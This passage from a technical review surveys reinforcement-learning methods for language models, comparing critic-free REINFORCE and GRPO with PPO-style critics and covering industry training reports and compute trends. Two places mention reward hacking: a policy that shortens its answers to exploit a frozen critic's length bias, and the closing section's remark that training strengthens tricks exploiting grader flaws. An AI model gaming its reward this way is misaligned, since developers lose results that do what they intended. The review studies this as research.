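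*Don't Waste Mistakes* describes a version of GRPO that penalizes confident wrong answers more than hesitant ones. Because the penalties differ, the model can learn even from a group in which every answer is wrong. This version beat ordinary GRPO on the MATH benchmark with a Llama and a Qwen model, especially on harder problems.

Groups that are entirely correct pose the opposite problem, and *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) tests whether adding artificial failures helps. Replacing the final answer of a correct solution with a wrong one gave lower accuracy than ordinary GRPO in models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights. This is expected from the argument about false penalties, since the method penalizes sound reasoning along with the wrong answer. Failures that the model had generated itself worked best.

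### Checks from other research groups

de Vries, Lawrence and Dai (2026), in *Follow the Winners*, provide a test of both the batch baseline and learning from successes. Their method stores recent completions in a buffer, repeatedly draws C of them at random, and finetunes the policy on the best K. It needs neither groups nor a critic. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, they compared it with GRPO, PPO and REINFORCE++ over five random seeds.

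With C at 5 and K at 1 or 2, the method learned about as fast as GRPO and PPO and reached similar success rates. With K at 3, its success rate peaked at around 40 percent and then collapsed. If 40 percent of the buffer is successful, about two-thirds of random draws of five contain fewer than three successes. In those cases, the method fills the remaining places with failures and trains the policy to imitate them, which lowers the success rate further.

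REINFORCE++ learned more slowly, and its results varied greatly between seeds. De Vries and colleagues conclude that on Sokoban a batch baseline is not enough to make up for the lack of groups or a critic. FlashREINFORCE's success may therefore not generalize, though they did not test FlashREINFORCE's filter or its averaging within completions.

The good results with K at 1 also limit what one can infer from FlashREINFORCE's failure when trained only on successes. On Search-R1, a question-answering task with a search tool, the method averaged 35.5 percent over three seeds, compared with published scores of 33.6 for GRPO and 32.5 for PPO. So a policy can learn to use a tool mainly from its successes. The method had two features that FlashREINFORCE's test lacked. Its buffer may help by keeping older and more varied solutions in the training data, and its KL penalty discourages the policy from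 moving far from its earlier behavior.

Liu, Yu and colleagues found in *Stable and Efficient Single-Rollout RL for Multimodal Reasoning* that existing single-completion methods were severely unstable and often collapsed on tasks that combine images and text.

The number of completions per prompt is also hard to study in isolation. *Faster Synchronous On-Policy RL via Straggler-Aware Group Sizing* (2026) points out that a comparison of group sizes is fair only with respect to what it holds fixed. Larger groups get more total completions if the number of prompts per update is fixed, and fewer prompts if the total number of completions is fixed, as in FlashREINFORCE's matched test.

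In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) held only the total number of completions fixed. They trained policies to play Snake with one group of 32 to 512 completions per update, so a budget of 6,144 completions allowed 192 updates with the smallest groups and 12 with the largest. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the group sizes performed similarly. Raising the rate to 5 × 10⁻⁶ improved the smallest groups' final score on the easy level from 0.587 to 0.900 and put them ahead of the larger ones, but at 10⁻⁵ scores collapsed toward zero. These results support frequent small updates, but they don't show how many prompts to sample per update, since every update used a single group.

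It does show that the learning rate can determine which set-up looks better. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about methods for selecting prompts. FlashREINFORCE's matched test used the same learning rate for both runs, so tuning the rate separately for each might have produced a gap in either direction.

Most of these experiments train Qwen models, usually with fewer than 8 billion weights, and test them mainly on mathematics. Xie and colleagues cite a finding that even random rewards can improve Qwen's results on such tests, so a gain on Qwen alone is weak evidence for any one method. The researchers also usually compare their own method with baselines they had less reason to tune. Programming remains largely untested. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* reports gains on coding benchmarks with one completion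 per prompt, but its method trains a critic, so the result doesn't show that plain REINFORCE could do the same.

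## Experiments that bring the critic back

Without a critic, every token in a completion gets the same advantage. If the policy fails to repair a program after thirty commands, the update penalizes the command that found the bug as heavily as the edit that broke the code. These mistakes average out over enough completions, but completions this long take a lot of compute to generate. A critic might make it possible to learn as much from fewer completions, and several research groups tested this in 2026.

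### Why a group mean is a baseline only for the prompt

A group mean estimates the policy's chance of success before it has written anything. That estimate goes out of date as the completion proceeds. Suppose that the policy solves a problem half the time, and that by the midpoint half of its attempts have an 80 percent chance of success and the rest 20 percent. With the group mean as the baseline, the mean squared advantage is about 0.25 at every token. A perfect critic would predict 0.8 or 0.2 at the midpoint, which lowers the figure there to 0.16. In general, the variance of the reward for a prompt x splits into two parts:

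$$\text{Var}(R \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{Var}(R \mid s_t)\right] + \text{Var}\left(V(s_t)\right)$$

Here s_t is the text before token t and V(s_t) is the true expected reward from that point. Both parts remain in the advantage even with an infinitely large group. A perfect critic removes the second part, which grows as the outcome becomes clearer.

Wei and colleagues measured how gradient noise grows with the length of the task, using small networks that control a simulated running robot. Their noise scale is roughly the number of attempts per update at which the noise equals the signal. Without a critic, the noise scale rose from 144 to 4,032 as the task grew from 5 actions to 200. They prove that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the noise scale grows at most in proportion to the number of actions, provided the gradient doesn't shrink.

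### How a critic gives tokens different advantages

Suppose a solution has three lines. The critic predicts a reward of 0.5 before the first line, 0.8 after it, and 0.1 after the second line, which contains a mistake. The final answer is wrong, so the reward is 0. PPO's λ parameter determines how the changes in prediction (+0.3, −0.7 and −0.1) combine into advantages.

| Method | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 |
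|---|---|---|---|
| Group mean of 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Critic, λ = 1 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| Critic, λ = 0.5 | −0.075 | −0.75 | −0.1 |
| Critic, λ = 0 | 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.1 |

At λ = 1, the critic puts the largest penalty on the slip and almost none on the last line, but the good first line still gets −0.5. That line gets proper credit only on average. Attempts that begin with it succeed 80 percent of the time, so its advantage averages 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3. At λ = 0, the first line gets 0.3 in every attempt, even a failed one.

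A wrong critic introduces bias when λ is below 1. Suppose it predicts 0.4 after the first line instead of 0.8. At λ = 0, the line's advantage is then −0.1 in every attempt, and generating more attempts doesn't correct it. At λ = 1, the same error changes only the baseline for the second line, which adds noise but no bias.

Long completions need a λ extremely close to 1. At λ = 0.95 and 8,192 tokens, the reward's weight in the first token's advantage is about 10⁻¹⁸², so the first token depends entirely on the critic. Venkatraman and colleagues point out that several earlier studies compared λ = 1 only with values this damaging. In their own test on a mixture of reasoning puzzles, a λ of 0.999888, which gives the reward a weight of 40 percent at the first token, clearly beat λ = 1. Some systems now set λ from the completion's length T:

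$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha T}$$

For long completions, the reward's weight at the first token is then about e^(−1/α), regardless of their length. That weight is 51 percent for α = 1.5 and 0.0045 percent for α = 0.1.

### How early a critic can tell good attempts from bad

These examples assume a critic that can judge an unfinished solution. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, tested how well a real critic does this. They trained one for 800 steps of PPO on mathematics, with a policy of 4 billion weights, and applied it to the beginnings of 1,024 solutions. They then measured the probability that the critic rates a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5.

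After 256 tokens this probability was already 0.96 across all problems, but mostly because the critic could recognize hard problems. Among attempts at the same problem, it was close to 0.5 at first, 0.60 after 1,024 tokens and 0.84 after 4,096. A group mean already accounts for a problem's difficulty, so the critic's extra contribution came late, after the policy had made many of its choices.

Critic-free training may also do more credit assignment than its uniform advantages suggest. In *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) argue that the gradient from later tokens flows back through the attention layers to earlier positions and carries some of the information a critic would supply. They prove this for an idealized model in which text and reward vary continuously. For real tokens, they bound the error, which is smaller when the policy is nearly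 certain of each token. But in GRPO the signal that flows back is multiplied by the same advantage at every position, so it reflects how earlier text made later text more likely, not whether the later text helped. Cheng and colleagues provided more direct evidence that a group can assign credit without a critic when they measured the cancellation between successful and failed attempts.

### Giving the critic the answer

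A partial solution is easier to judge if you know the answer, and a baseline may use the answer even if the policy doesn't see it. Venkatraman and colleagues therefore gave a critic this privileged information and kept λ at 1, so that the critic could reduce noise without biasing the gradient.

They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on three kinds of task. For the mixed reasoning puzzles, the privileged critic received the correct answer. For CodeIO, where the policy predicts a program's output or finds a suitable input, the critic received the other three completions in the group and their rewards. For Sudoku, which the policy filled in one cell per turn, the critic received the solved grid. Training with the privileged critic produced the highest training reward in every setting, averaged over two or three random seeds. Its lead over training with an ordinary critic was largest on Sudoku, where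 an ordinary critic has to solve much of the puzzle itself to tell whether a half-filled grid can still be completed.

The ordinary critic did better than the group mean on the reasoning puzzles, slightly worse on CodeIO and clearly worse on Sudoku, the longest task, where a critic should in theory help most. It had only 20 steps of training before the policy began to learn.

The critic-free runs were a fair comparison in most respects, with the same policy settings and number of completions. The runs with a critic used more computation, because the critic needed its own processors. The batches were small, at 64 or 128 completions, which favours any method that reduces noise. The puzzle runs with one completion per prompt had no critic-free counterpart, although one could have been run with the batch mean as the baseline.

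### Using a critic only when it helps

The standard measure of a critic's accuracy is explained variance, the share of the variation in rewards that its predictions account for:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(R - V)}{\text{Var}(R)}$$

In the midpoint example, a perfect critic has an explained variance of 1 − 0.16/0.25, or 0.36. *EVPO* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that explained variance becomes negative when the variance of the critic's errors exceeds the variance of the true expected rewards. The critic then adds more noise than it removes, so a constant baseline is better. The method computes explained variance for the attempts at each prompt and uses the critic if the value is positive and the group mean otherwise.

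A new critic can harm training for a long time. In one experiment that trained a policy with PPO on Sokoban, the critic's explained variance stayed low for about 150 steps. Replacing the critic with a mean for the first 50 steps made learning faster and steadier, and so did training the critic alone for 200 steps beforehand. The table shows the best success rates, in percent, for a 7-billion-weight model on mathematics and a 3-billion-weight model on the other tasks.

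| | Sokoban | FrozenLake | WebShop | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.9 | 13.3 | 2.5 | 33.2 |
| GRPO | 15.6 | 23.4 | 14.3 | 37.9 |
| PPO | 31.4 | 61.1 | 25.2 | 37.3 |
| EVPO | 60.4 | 68.4 | 30.3 | 41.6 |

FrozenLake is a game about crossing slippery ice, and WebShop is a simulated online shop. EVPO's large lead over PPO on Sokoban is good evidence for switching, since both methods used the same critic and learning rates. The comparison with GRPO is much weaker evidence. GRPO hardly improved on the untrained model on Sokoban, whereas de Vries and colleagues found that GRPO learned the game about as fast as PPO. Pan and colleagues tuned the learning rates for PPO and reused them for GRPO, which may explain the difference. The mathematics test had only 32 problems, so EVPO's lead of 3.7 points over GRPO amounts to about one problem.

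Switching also discards useful information. If two estimates have independent errors, the best combination gives some weight even to the worse one. A critic whose errors have twice the variance of the mean's should still get a weight of one third. TETHER, a second method from Venkatraman and colleagues, blends the two:

$$b_{i,t} = (1-\rho)\, b_i + \rho\, V(s_{i,t})$$

Here bᵢ is the leave-one-out baseline. The weight ρ starts at 0, and after each batch the algorithm moves it toward the value that would have best predicted the rewards. The new value applies only to the next batch, so no completion influences its own baseline. TETHER beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks. It also beat the group mean on the reasoning puzzles and formal proofs and matched it on CodeIO, but did worse on Sudoku. A team that already samples groups would therefore probably gain only modestly from adding an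 ordinary critic, even with this safeguard.

### Two ways a critic destabilizes PPO

In *EasyPPO*, Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of bad critics. One is training the critic without the completions that reach the length limit. Many systems leave these completions out of the policy update because their rewards are unreliable. If they are left out of the critic's training too, the critic predicts the average reward of finished completions only.

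Suppose the policy finishes half of its completions, which earn 0.6 on average, and the truncated half earn 0. A critic trained on all completions predicts 0.3, so finished completions have an average advantage of 0.3 and the policy learns to finish. A critic trained only on finished completions predicts 0.6, so finished completions have an average advantage of zero and nothing discourages the policy from reaching the length limit. This happened when Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on open-ended programming problems. Finished programs kept improving, but the share of truncated completions approached 100 percent.

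The other cause is that some prompts have much more variable rewards than others. With squared error as the critic's loss, the expected squared length of its gradient for a prompt is proportional to:

$$\left(V - \mathbb{E}[R]\right)^2 + \text{Var}(R)$$

As the predictions improve, the first term shrinks and the second remains, so the prompts whose rewards vary most dominate the critic's updates. EasyPPO divides each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation of its rewards. It also splits the critic's batch into four parts and limits the size of each part's gradient, so that an extreme completion affects fewer others.

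| Best validation result | Programming | AIME 2024 | Questions with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.90 | 64.06 | 39.48 |
| PPO, truncated completions train only the critic | 13.91 | 60.73 | 41.74 |
| EasyPPO | 14.82 | 65.52 | 43.22 |

The gains are small, and on AIME the lead over PPO is less than half a problem out of 30. Stability improved more. In three programming runs with different initial critics, EasyPPO never collapsed, while the version in the middle row collapsed twice. Zhou and colleagues used λ = 1, so a biased advantage estimate can't explain the failures in the programming runs that trained the critic on every completion.

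Li and colleagues blame the policy's updates instead. Their runs became stable once they took one step on each whole batch. But Zhou and colleagues also took one policy step per batch, and PPO still collapsed repeatedly on programming. Right-or-wrong rewards for mathematics vary less from prompt to prompt than rewards for graded programs, so taking one policy step per batch may be enough only for mathematics.

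*EasyPPO* shows how to make PPO more reliable, but it does not test a critic-free method, so it gives no evidence that a critic is better than none. It also samples 16 or 32 completions per prompt to estimate the standard deviations, which is enough for a good leave-one-out baseline without a critic.

### Agents with one completion per prompt

A critic is more attractive if it can replace the group, because training then doesn't have to wait for the group's slowest completion. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes SAO, which trains on each completion as it arrives and gets its baseline from a critic.

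SAO updates the critic twice for every policy update. It keeps the critic's attention layers fixed because their gradients were unstable. When the policy calls a tool, SAO compares the critic's prediction at the end of the call with its prediction at the start of the policy's next message, skipping the tool's output. It also masks tokens with extreme importance ratios. Hou and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics with a Python tool and, separately, on software repair. Both SAO and GRPO used 128 completions per update, from 128 prompts in SAO and 16 in GRPO.

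| Accuracy, percent | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | IMOAnswerBench | SWE-Bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 80.4 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 23.0 |
| GRPO with SAO's token masking | 93.5 | 70.8 | 70.0 | 27.0 |
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 | 74.0 | 29.8 |

GRPO without the masking collapsed after about 160 steps, so most of the improvement over ordinary GRPO came from the masking. GRPO with the masking is a strong baseline, and SAO scored about 4 points higher on mathematics. The two performed alike for 400 steps before SAO began to do better. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, SAO solved 14 more, a difference that could be due to chance.

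However, SAO differs from GRPO both in having a critic and in covering eight times as many prompts per update. A run with one completion per prompt and no critic would separate these effects. Hou and colleagues tried one that used the average of the last eight rewards for the same prompt as its baseline. It reached 79.8 percent on AIME 2025 and 55.3 percent on BeyondAIME, hardly different from the starting model.

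This is a poor version of the critic-free method. With one completion per prompt, collecting eight rewards for a prompt takes eight passes through the data, so the average is either based on very few rewards or badly out of date. FlashREINFORCE's baseline, the mean of the current batch, kept a policy using tools over hundreds of updates. SAO's results show that a carefully trained critic can beat a well-stabilized group method on long tasks, but not whether a good single-completion baseline would have done as well.

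### Using the critic as the reward

Li and colleagues also replaced the reward. They froze their trained critic and used its prediction at the last token to decide whether a completion counted as correct. This lets an unfinished solution earn a reward, so training doesn't have to wait for long completions to end.

The policy could easily exploit the critic's raw predictions. Among attempts at the same problem with the same outcome, the critic rated longer ones lower, and a policy trained on these ratings shortened its answers by 73 percent within 100 steps. Correcting for length helped at first, and one run reached 29.2 percent on AIME 2026 before declining, compared with a peak of 25.0 percent for PPO with real rewards. Training was stable only when a threshold turned the corrected prediction into a reward of 1 or 0, so that the policy gained nothing by pushing the prediction further above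 the threshold.

After 300 steps, this version averaged 41.1 percent on four benchmarks, and PPO with real rewards averaged 41.8. The model had started at 40.0, so the scores are close partly because neither method improved it much. Training the critic also took about 560,000 completions with checked answers. In a run that limited completions to 1,024 tokens, almost none finished, the critic became unreliable, and validation accuracy fell from 49.1 to 39.1 percent.

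Freezing the critic cut the time per step from 582 to 421 seconds, which suggests that training it takes about 160 seconds per step. REINFORCE with an answer key avoids both this training and the critic's forward pass, but *Unlocking the Critic* does not compare the two methods. When a program can check answers with little compute, a learned critic is worth using only if it helps by rewarding unfinished work. In the experiments, this worked only when completions were long enough for the critic to evaluate.

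### Batch size, length and the price of a critic

Most of these studies used a single batch size for each task, which matters because larger batches reduce noise but leave bias unchanged. Wei and colleagues varied it. They describe an estimator by its noise scale ν and its alignment c, the cosine of the angle between its average gradient and the true one. For a batch of B completions, the expected cosine with the true gradient is approximately:

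$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

Suppose a critic gives c = 0.7 and ν = 500, and a group mean gives c = 1 and ν = 4,000. With 128 completions, the cosines are 0.32 for the critic and 0.18 for the group mean. With 16,384, they are 0.69 and 0.90. The group mean has the higher cosine above about 2,900 completions.

Their language-model runs followed this pattern. On mathematics with Qwen2.5-3B, the best of three PPO variants led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with 4 or 16 completions per update. At 1,024 and 4,096 completions, GRPO matched or beat all three. On command-line tasks with Qwen3.5-4B, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at 128 and 512 completions, and the methods were within 0.6 points of each other at 2,048. PPO with 128 completions matched GRPO with 512 while using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342.

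GRPO was a strong comparison here, with the same policy loss as PPO and groups of 16 on the command-line tasks. It was a weaker comparison in the smallest mathematics batches, where four completions meant two attempts at each of two problems. PPO also had a strong critic, which received reference solutions or the hidden tests and, on the command-line tasks, had already trained on 16,000 completions. If that preparation took as much computation per completion as the run itself, it would add about 57 GPU-hours, and PPO would still need less than half of GRPO's computation.

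For short answers, leaving out the critic is still the better default. The critic did not help in the 2024 comparisons on human preferences, and in mathematics its advantage disappears at batch sizes that many systems already use. The case for a critic is stronger when a completion involves dozens of tool calls and the budget allows only a few hundred completions per update. Even then, the critic needs training before the policy starts to learn, a λ close to 1 and, if possible, access to the answer or the tests. Venkatraman and colleagues' Sudoku runs show that an unprepared critic isn't necessarily useful just because the task is long.

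If the environment allows only one attempt per prompt, there is no group to average, so the baseline has to come from a critic or an average over other prompts. Hou and colleagues simulated this with a writing task in which the preferred style changed during training, and the critic adapted faster than an average of the last 128 rewards. When groups are available, explained variance across a whole batch can overstate how good a critic is, because a critic can raise it just by recognizing hard prompts. It is more useful to compare how well the critic and the leave-one-out mean predict the outcomes of attempts at the same prompt.

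## Reports from working systems

Most of the experiments so far used small or medium-sized models to study an algorithm. Companies have also used REINFORCE and close variants to train models for release, though they rarely publish a matched comparison with another algorithm.

### Developers that name their algorithm

Google finetuned the first Gemma models, with 2 and 7 billion weights, using a variant of REINFORCE with a KL penalty for moving away from the supervised model, according to its 2024 report. It trained the reward model on people's comparisons between pairs of answers. For Gemma 2, Google wrote only that its algorithm was similar to the one for Gemma 1.1, an intermediate release, so we can only infer that Gemma 2 used REINFORCE. For Gemma 3, in 2025, Google reported a different method, which trains the policy to imitate the best of several of its own answers.

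Apple trained the language models it described in 2024 using leave-one-out advantages and rewards based on human preferences. It kept each new policy close to the previous one with a KL penalty instead of PPO's clipping. Cohere, where several *Back to Basics* authors worked, trained its 2025 model Command A with contrastive policy gradient, a related method that can also learn from older completions.

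The most informative example for preference rewards comes from NVIDIA, which in 2024 used REINFORCE to train Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct further, with a reward model based on NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference dataset. The score on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests where a language model judges the answers, rose from 55.7 to 85.0. Answers also became about a quarter longer, and such judges tend to favour long answers. But the score on AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for length, rose from 38.1 to 57.6, so length can't explain the whole gain. The report is also one of the few on a product that compare training methods. NVIDIA trained versions with DPO and PPO as well, and released the one trained with REINFORCE.

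In 2025, the Chinese company MiniMax described CISPO, a close variant of REINFORCE for checkable rewards, which it used to train M1, a model with 456 billion weights. CISPO multiplies each token's score by a truncated importance ratio and a GRPO-style advantage. MiniMax chose truncation over PPO's clipping because clipping had been removing rare words such as "however" and "recheck" from the gradient, and these words often mark where the model reconsiders its reasoning.

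### Developers that don't

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the reinforcement-learning algorithms behind their strongest models. Some companies that release their models' weights give little more detail. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling*, the July 2026 announcement of a model with 975 billion weights, describes asynchronous reinforcement learning on more than 30 million completions in two long, stable runs, but does not name the algorithm. The company sells a training service with a REINFORCE-style loss, so it may have used something similar for Inkling, but that is a guess.

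According to the announcement, Inkling's reasoning scores improved log-linearly, with each doubling of the training adding about the same number of points. Microsoft AI (2026) reports the same pattern for MAI-Thinking-1, a model with 1 trillion weights. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning keeps improving models at large scale, but you can't conclude much about REINFORCE from it unless you know how the advantages and the loss were computed.

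The reinforcement learning algorithm that a report names may account for only part of the finished model's training. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes a method that became common in 2026. A developer trains several specialist models, each in one domain, and then trains a single student on its own completions, with guidance from the specialists. Lambert's examples include DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. In such a system, the specialists are trained with reinforcement learning, and the model that people use learns largely by imitating them.

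### What training software offers

Hugging Face's open-source library TRL includes an RLOO trainer. The trainer puts the KL penalty in the reward, with a strength of 0.05, and by default makes one update per batch, which is ordinary REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline. If the user sets several updates per batch, it uses PPO's clipping. Both algorithms are called RLOO, so the number of updates per batch determines which one a TRL experiment has tested.

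TRL's default group size for RLOO is two, which gives the noisiest possible leave-one-out baseline, while its default for GRPO is eight. A comparison of the two methods at their default settings therefore mostly measures the effect of group size.

Tinker, the training service from Thinking Machines, lets customers write a training loop on their own computer while the company's processors do the sampling and the gradient computation. Its documentation, which includes Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer*, lists importance sampling, PPO, CISPO and DRO as built-in losses for reinforcement learning, and customers can also write their own. For one completion, the importance-sampling loss and its gradient are:

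$$L = -\sum_t \rho_t A_t, \qquad \nabla L = -\sum_t A_t\, \rho_t\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The second formula follows from the first because the gradient of a ratio is the ratio times the score. If the sampling and training probabilities agree, every ratio ρ is 1 and the update is plain REINFORCE. The customer supplies the advantages A, so the same loss works with any baseline.

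The company Prime Intellect built its open-source framework, PRIME-RL, for asynchronous training. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) used it to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights. Anyone in the world could contribute computers to generate the completions, so a separate program had to check that these untrusted machines had run the right model. The algorithm was a modified GRPO, so INTELLECT-2 is evidence for critic-free training under policy lag but not for plain REINFORCE. The company also used its own training software for the larger INTELLECT-3, which has 106 billion weights (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, *INTELLECT-3*).

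Score centering, the correction that stops mismatched engines from pulling the policy in a fixed direction, has begun to reach commercial tools. Lambert cites Tinker's StableReinforce and Ripple-65B as examples of its adoption. Tinker's documentation does not list StableReinforce among its losses, but it may be older than the feature.

### A forecasting model trained on real events

Mantic, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, describes a complete example in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines Lab. Mantic used Tinker to train gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to estimate the probability that an event would happen before a given date. The training set had about 10,000 questions of this kind, from August 2024 to December 2025. All were settled by the end of that period, but after the model's original training data ended.

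Before training, search agents gathered background on each question and summarized it in a prompt. The policy read the prompt, reasoned about it and described several scenarios for when the event might occur, with a weight for each. Software combined the scenarios into a single probability p. The reward was based on the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error. In the form where higher is better, it is:

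$$r = 1 - (p - o)^2$$

where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the true chance of the event is q, the expected reward is 1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)². This is highest when p equals q, so the policy earns the most by giving its honest estimate. Forecasters call a score with this property strictly proper.

Mantic used essentially REINFORCE, which it calls a "standard policy gradient". It used the group mean as the baseline, did not divide by the standard deviation, and used importance ratios to correct for differences between the sampling and training engines. It trained with groups of eight and a batch size of 64, because larger batches tended to make training unstable. Mantic does not explain this instability, which is surprising because a larger batch should reduce noise.

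Leaving out the standard deviation matters more here than in mathematics. Suppose an event has a 70 percent chance of happening and a group contains two forecasts, 0.7 and 0.9.

| Forecast | Reward if it happens | Reward if it doesn't | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 |

The event happens seven times out of ten, and in those cases the overconfident forecast gets the higher reward. Subtracting the group mean gives this forecast an advantage of 0.04 when the event happens and −0.16 when it doesn't. The average is −0.02, so over many questions the policy learns to prefer 0.7. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the advantages to 1 and −1, which average to +0.4, so the policy learns to make overconfident forecasts. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an earlier project on forecasting, also removed this division from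 GRPO, to keep the gradients proportional to the Brier loss.

The Brier score also suits REINFORCE because eight forecasts of the same event almost never get the same reward, so nearly every group provides a training signal. The reward also stays between 0 and 1. Mantic first considered the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, which is also strictly proper, but found training less stable with it. If an event happens, lowering its forecast from 0.01 to 0.001 reduces the reward by 2.3 under the logarithmic score but by only 0.018 under the Brier score. A few overconfident forecasts can therefore dominate a batch under the logarithmic score.

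Mantic tested the model on questions from a 2025 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. On the site's scale, always answering 50 percent scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. The model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general-purpose models in the comparison, including Gemini 3 Pro. Equivalently, the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the actual outcomes rose from about 0.65 to 0.69. Without the research summaries and the scenario tool, training added only 3 points and the model never reached the full system's score before training, so good inputs mattered at least as much as the reinforcement learning.

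The narrow lead over other models is less certain than the improvement itself. The test questions came from the second quarter of 2025, but the training questions ran until December. The policy had therefore earned rewards on events from the test period and later, while Mantic had chosen competing models whose knowledge ended before the tournament began. A model can't learn much about specific events from ten thousand rewards, but it could learn how often things happened in 2025. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* avoided this problem by testing only on questions later than its training data, and the recipe in Thinking Machines Lab's *Forecasting with RL* also splits its questions by date. Mantic's result shows that a simple algorithm was sufficient for this task, but not whether PPO or ordinary GRPO would have done better, because Mantic did not train a second model with either.

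### How much computation goes into reinforcement learning

In early 2025, reinforcement learning added little to the computing time needed to train a model. Lambert has collected figures for three models whose developers published enough to compare reinforcement learning with pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. The figures are in GPU-hours, and one GPU-hour is one processor running for an hour.

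| Model | Pretraining, GPU-hours | Reinforcement learning, GPU-hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | About 0.05 |
| Beam, October 2026 | Under 4.1 million | About 7.1 million | Over 1.7 |
| Inkling 2 Small, November 2026 | About 0.11 million | About 0.44 million | About 4 |

The first row comes from DeepSeek's own papers. Reflection AI released Beam, a model with 501 billion weights, on October 16 (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*). Reflection stated that it ran reinforcement learning on 10,500 processors for four weeks, or 7.1 million processor-hours, and generated more than 100 million completions. Each completion therefore took about four minutes of one processor's time, including the training on it. The last row is the least certain because Thinking Machines gave the length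 of Inkling 2 Small's pretraining but not the number of processors, which Lambert estimated.

DeepSeek used the H800, a much slower chip than the GB300 that Reflection used, so only the ratios, not the hours, are comparable between rows. Lambert points out that even the ratios overstate reinforcement learning's share of the arithmetic, because processors spend much of that stage generating text, which leaves much of their capacity idle.

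The research firm SemiAnalysis, in an estimate Lambert reproduces, has pretraining's share of the combined computation of Anthropic and OpenAI falling from 67 percent in early 2024 to 7 percent in late 2026. The share used for reinforcement learning and other work done on a model after pretraining rises from 5 to 55 percent. These are outside estimates, and the figures for the later quarters are projections.

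Spending more does not guarantee a better model. In Reflection's own table, its model Beam trails DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a model of similar size, on seven of nine benchmarks, according to *Reflection AI, 활성 23B로 추론 연산을 줄인 501B 오픈 웨이트 모델 Beam* (2026), a summary on a Korean programmers' forum. Reflection promotes Beam mainly as cheap to run.

At this scale, choices that earlier sections treated as technical details can use up hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours. If a run like Beam's collapses and the engineers have to go back one day, they lose 252,000 GPU-hours. The 8.7 percent loss of sampling speed that Shen and colleagues measured for aligned engines would add at most 0.7 million GPU-hours to the same run, and less to the extent that the processors were training instead of sampling. Preventing the loss of three days would make up for that. MiniMax's *Forge V2.0* (2026) describes reinforcement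 learning on a similar scale, with a model of 3 trillion weights and a cluster of 10,000 processors. The company had trained M1 on 512 processors the year before.

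## Measuring which behaviours the reward strengthens

REINFORCE strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. The update multiplies the gradient of a whole completion's log-probability by that completion's advantage, so a positive advantage strengthens the reasoning that found the answer along with the tone, the formatting and any trick that exploited a flaw in the grader. The calculation doesn't include the developer's reason for choosing the reward, so training can produce a policy that earns high reward without doing what the developer intended.

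### The covariance rule

Take one prompt, and let z(y) be 1 if completion y has some trait, such as an apology or a tool call, and 0 if it doesn't. The average of z is the rate of the trait. Suppose that an update of size η reweights every completion by its advantage, with the mean reward r̄ as the baseline:

$$\pi'(y) = \pi(y)\left[1 + \eta\,(r(y) - \bar r)\right]$$

The new probabilities still add up to 1 because the advantages average to zero. The new rate is:

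$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[z] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[z] + \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[z\,(r - \bar r)] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[z] + \eta\,\text{Cov}(z, r)$$

The rate of a trait changes in proportion to the covariance between the trait and the reward. If half of the completions have the trait and receive a reward of 0.6, and the rest receive 0.4, the covariance is 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.05. A step of size 1 then raises the rate from 50 to about 55 percent. The change is the same whether the trait caused the higher reward or only occurred alongside it.

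Evolutionary theorists know this covariance as the selection term of the Price equation. As *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026) explains, the full equation adds a transmission term for systematic differences between ancestors and descendants. The rule above has no such term, because it assumes that each completion's probability responds only to its own advantage. In a language model, all completions share the same weights, so strengthening one completion changes others. The first-order change under REINFORCE is then an inner product of two gradients:

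$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[z] \approx \eta\,\langle \nabla \mathbb{E}[z],\; \nabla \mathbb{E}[r] \rangle$$

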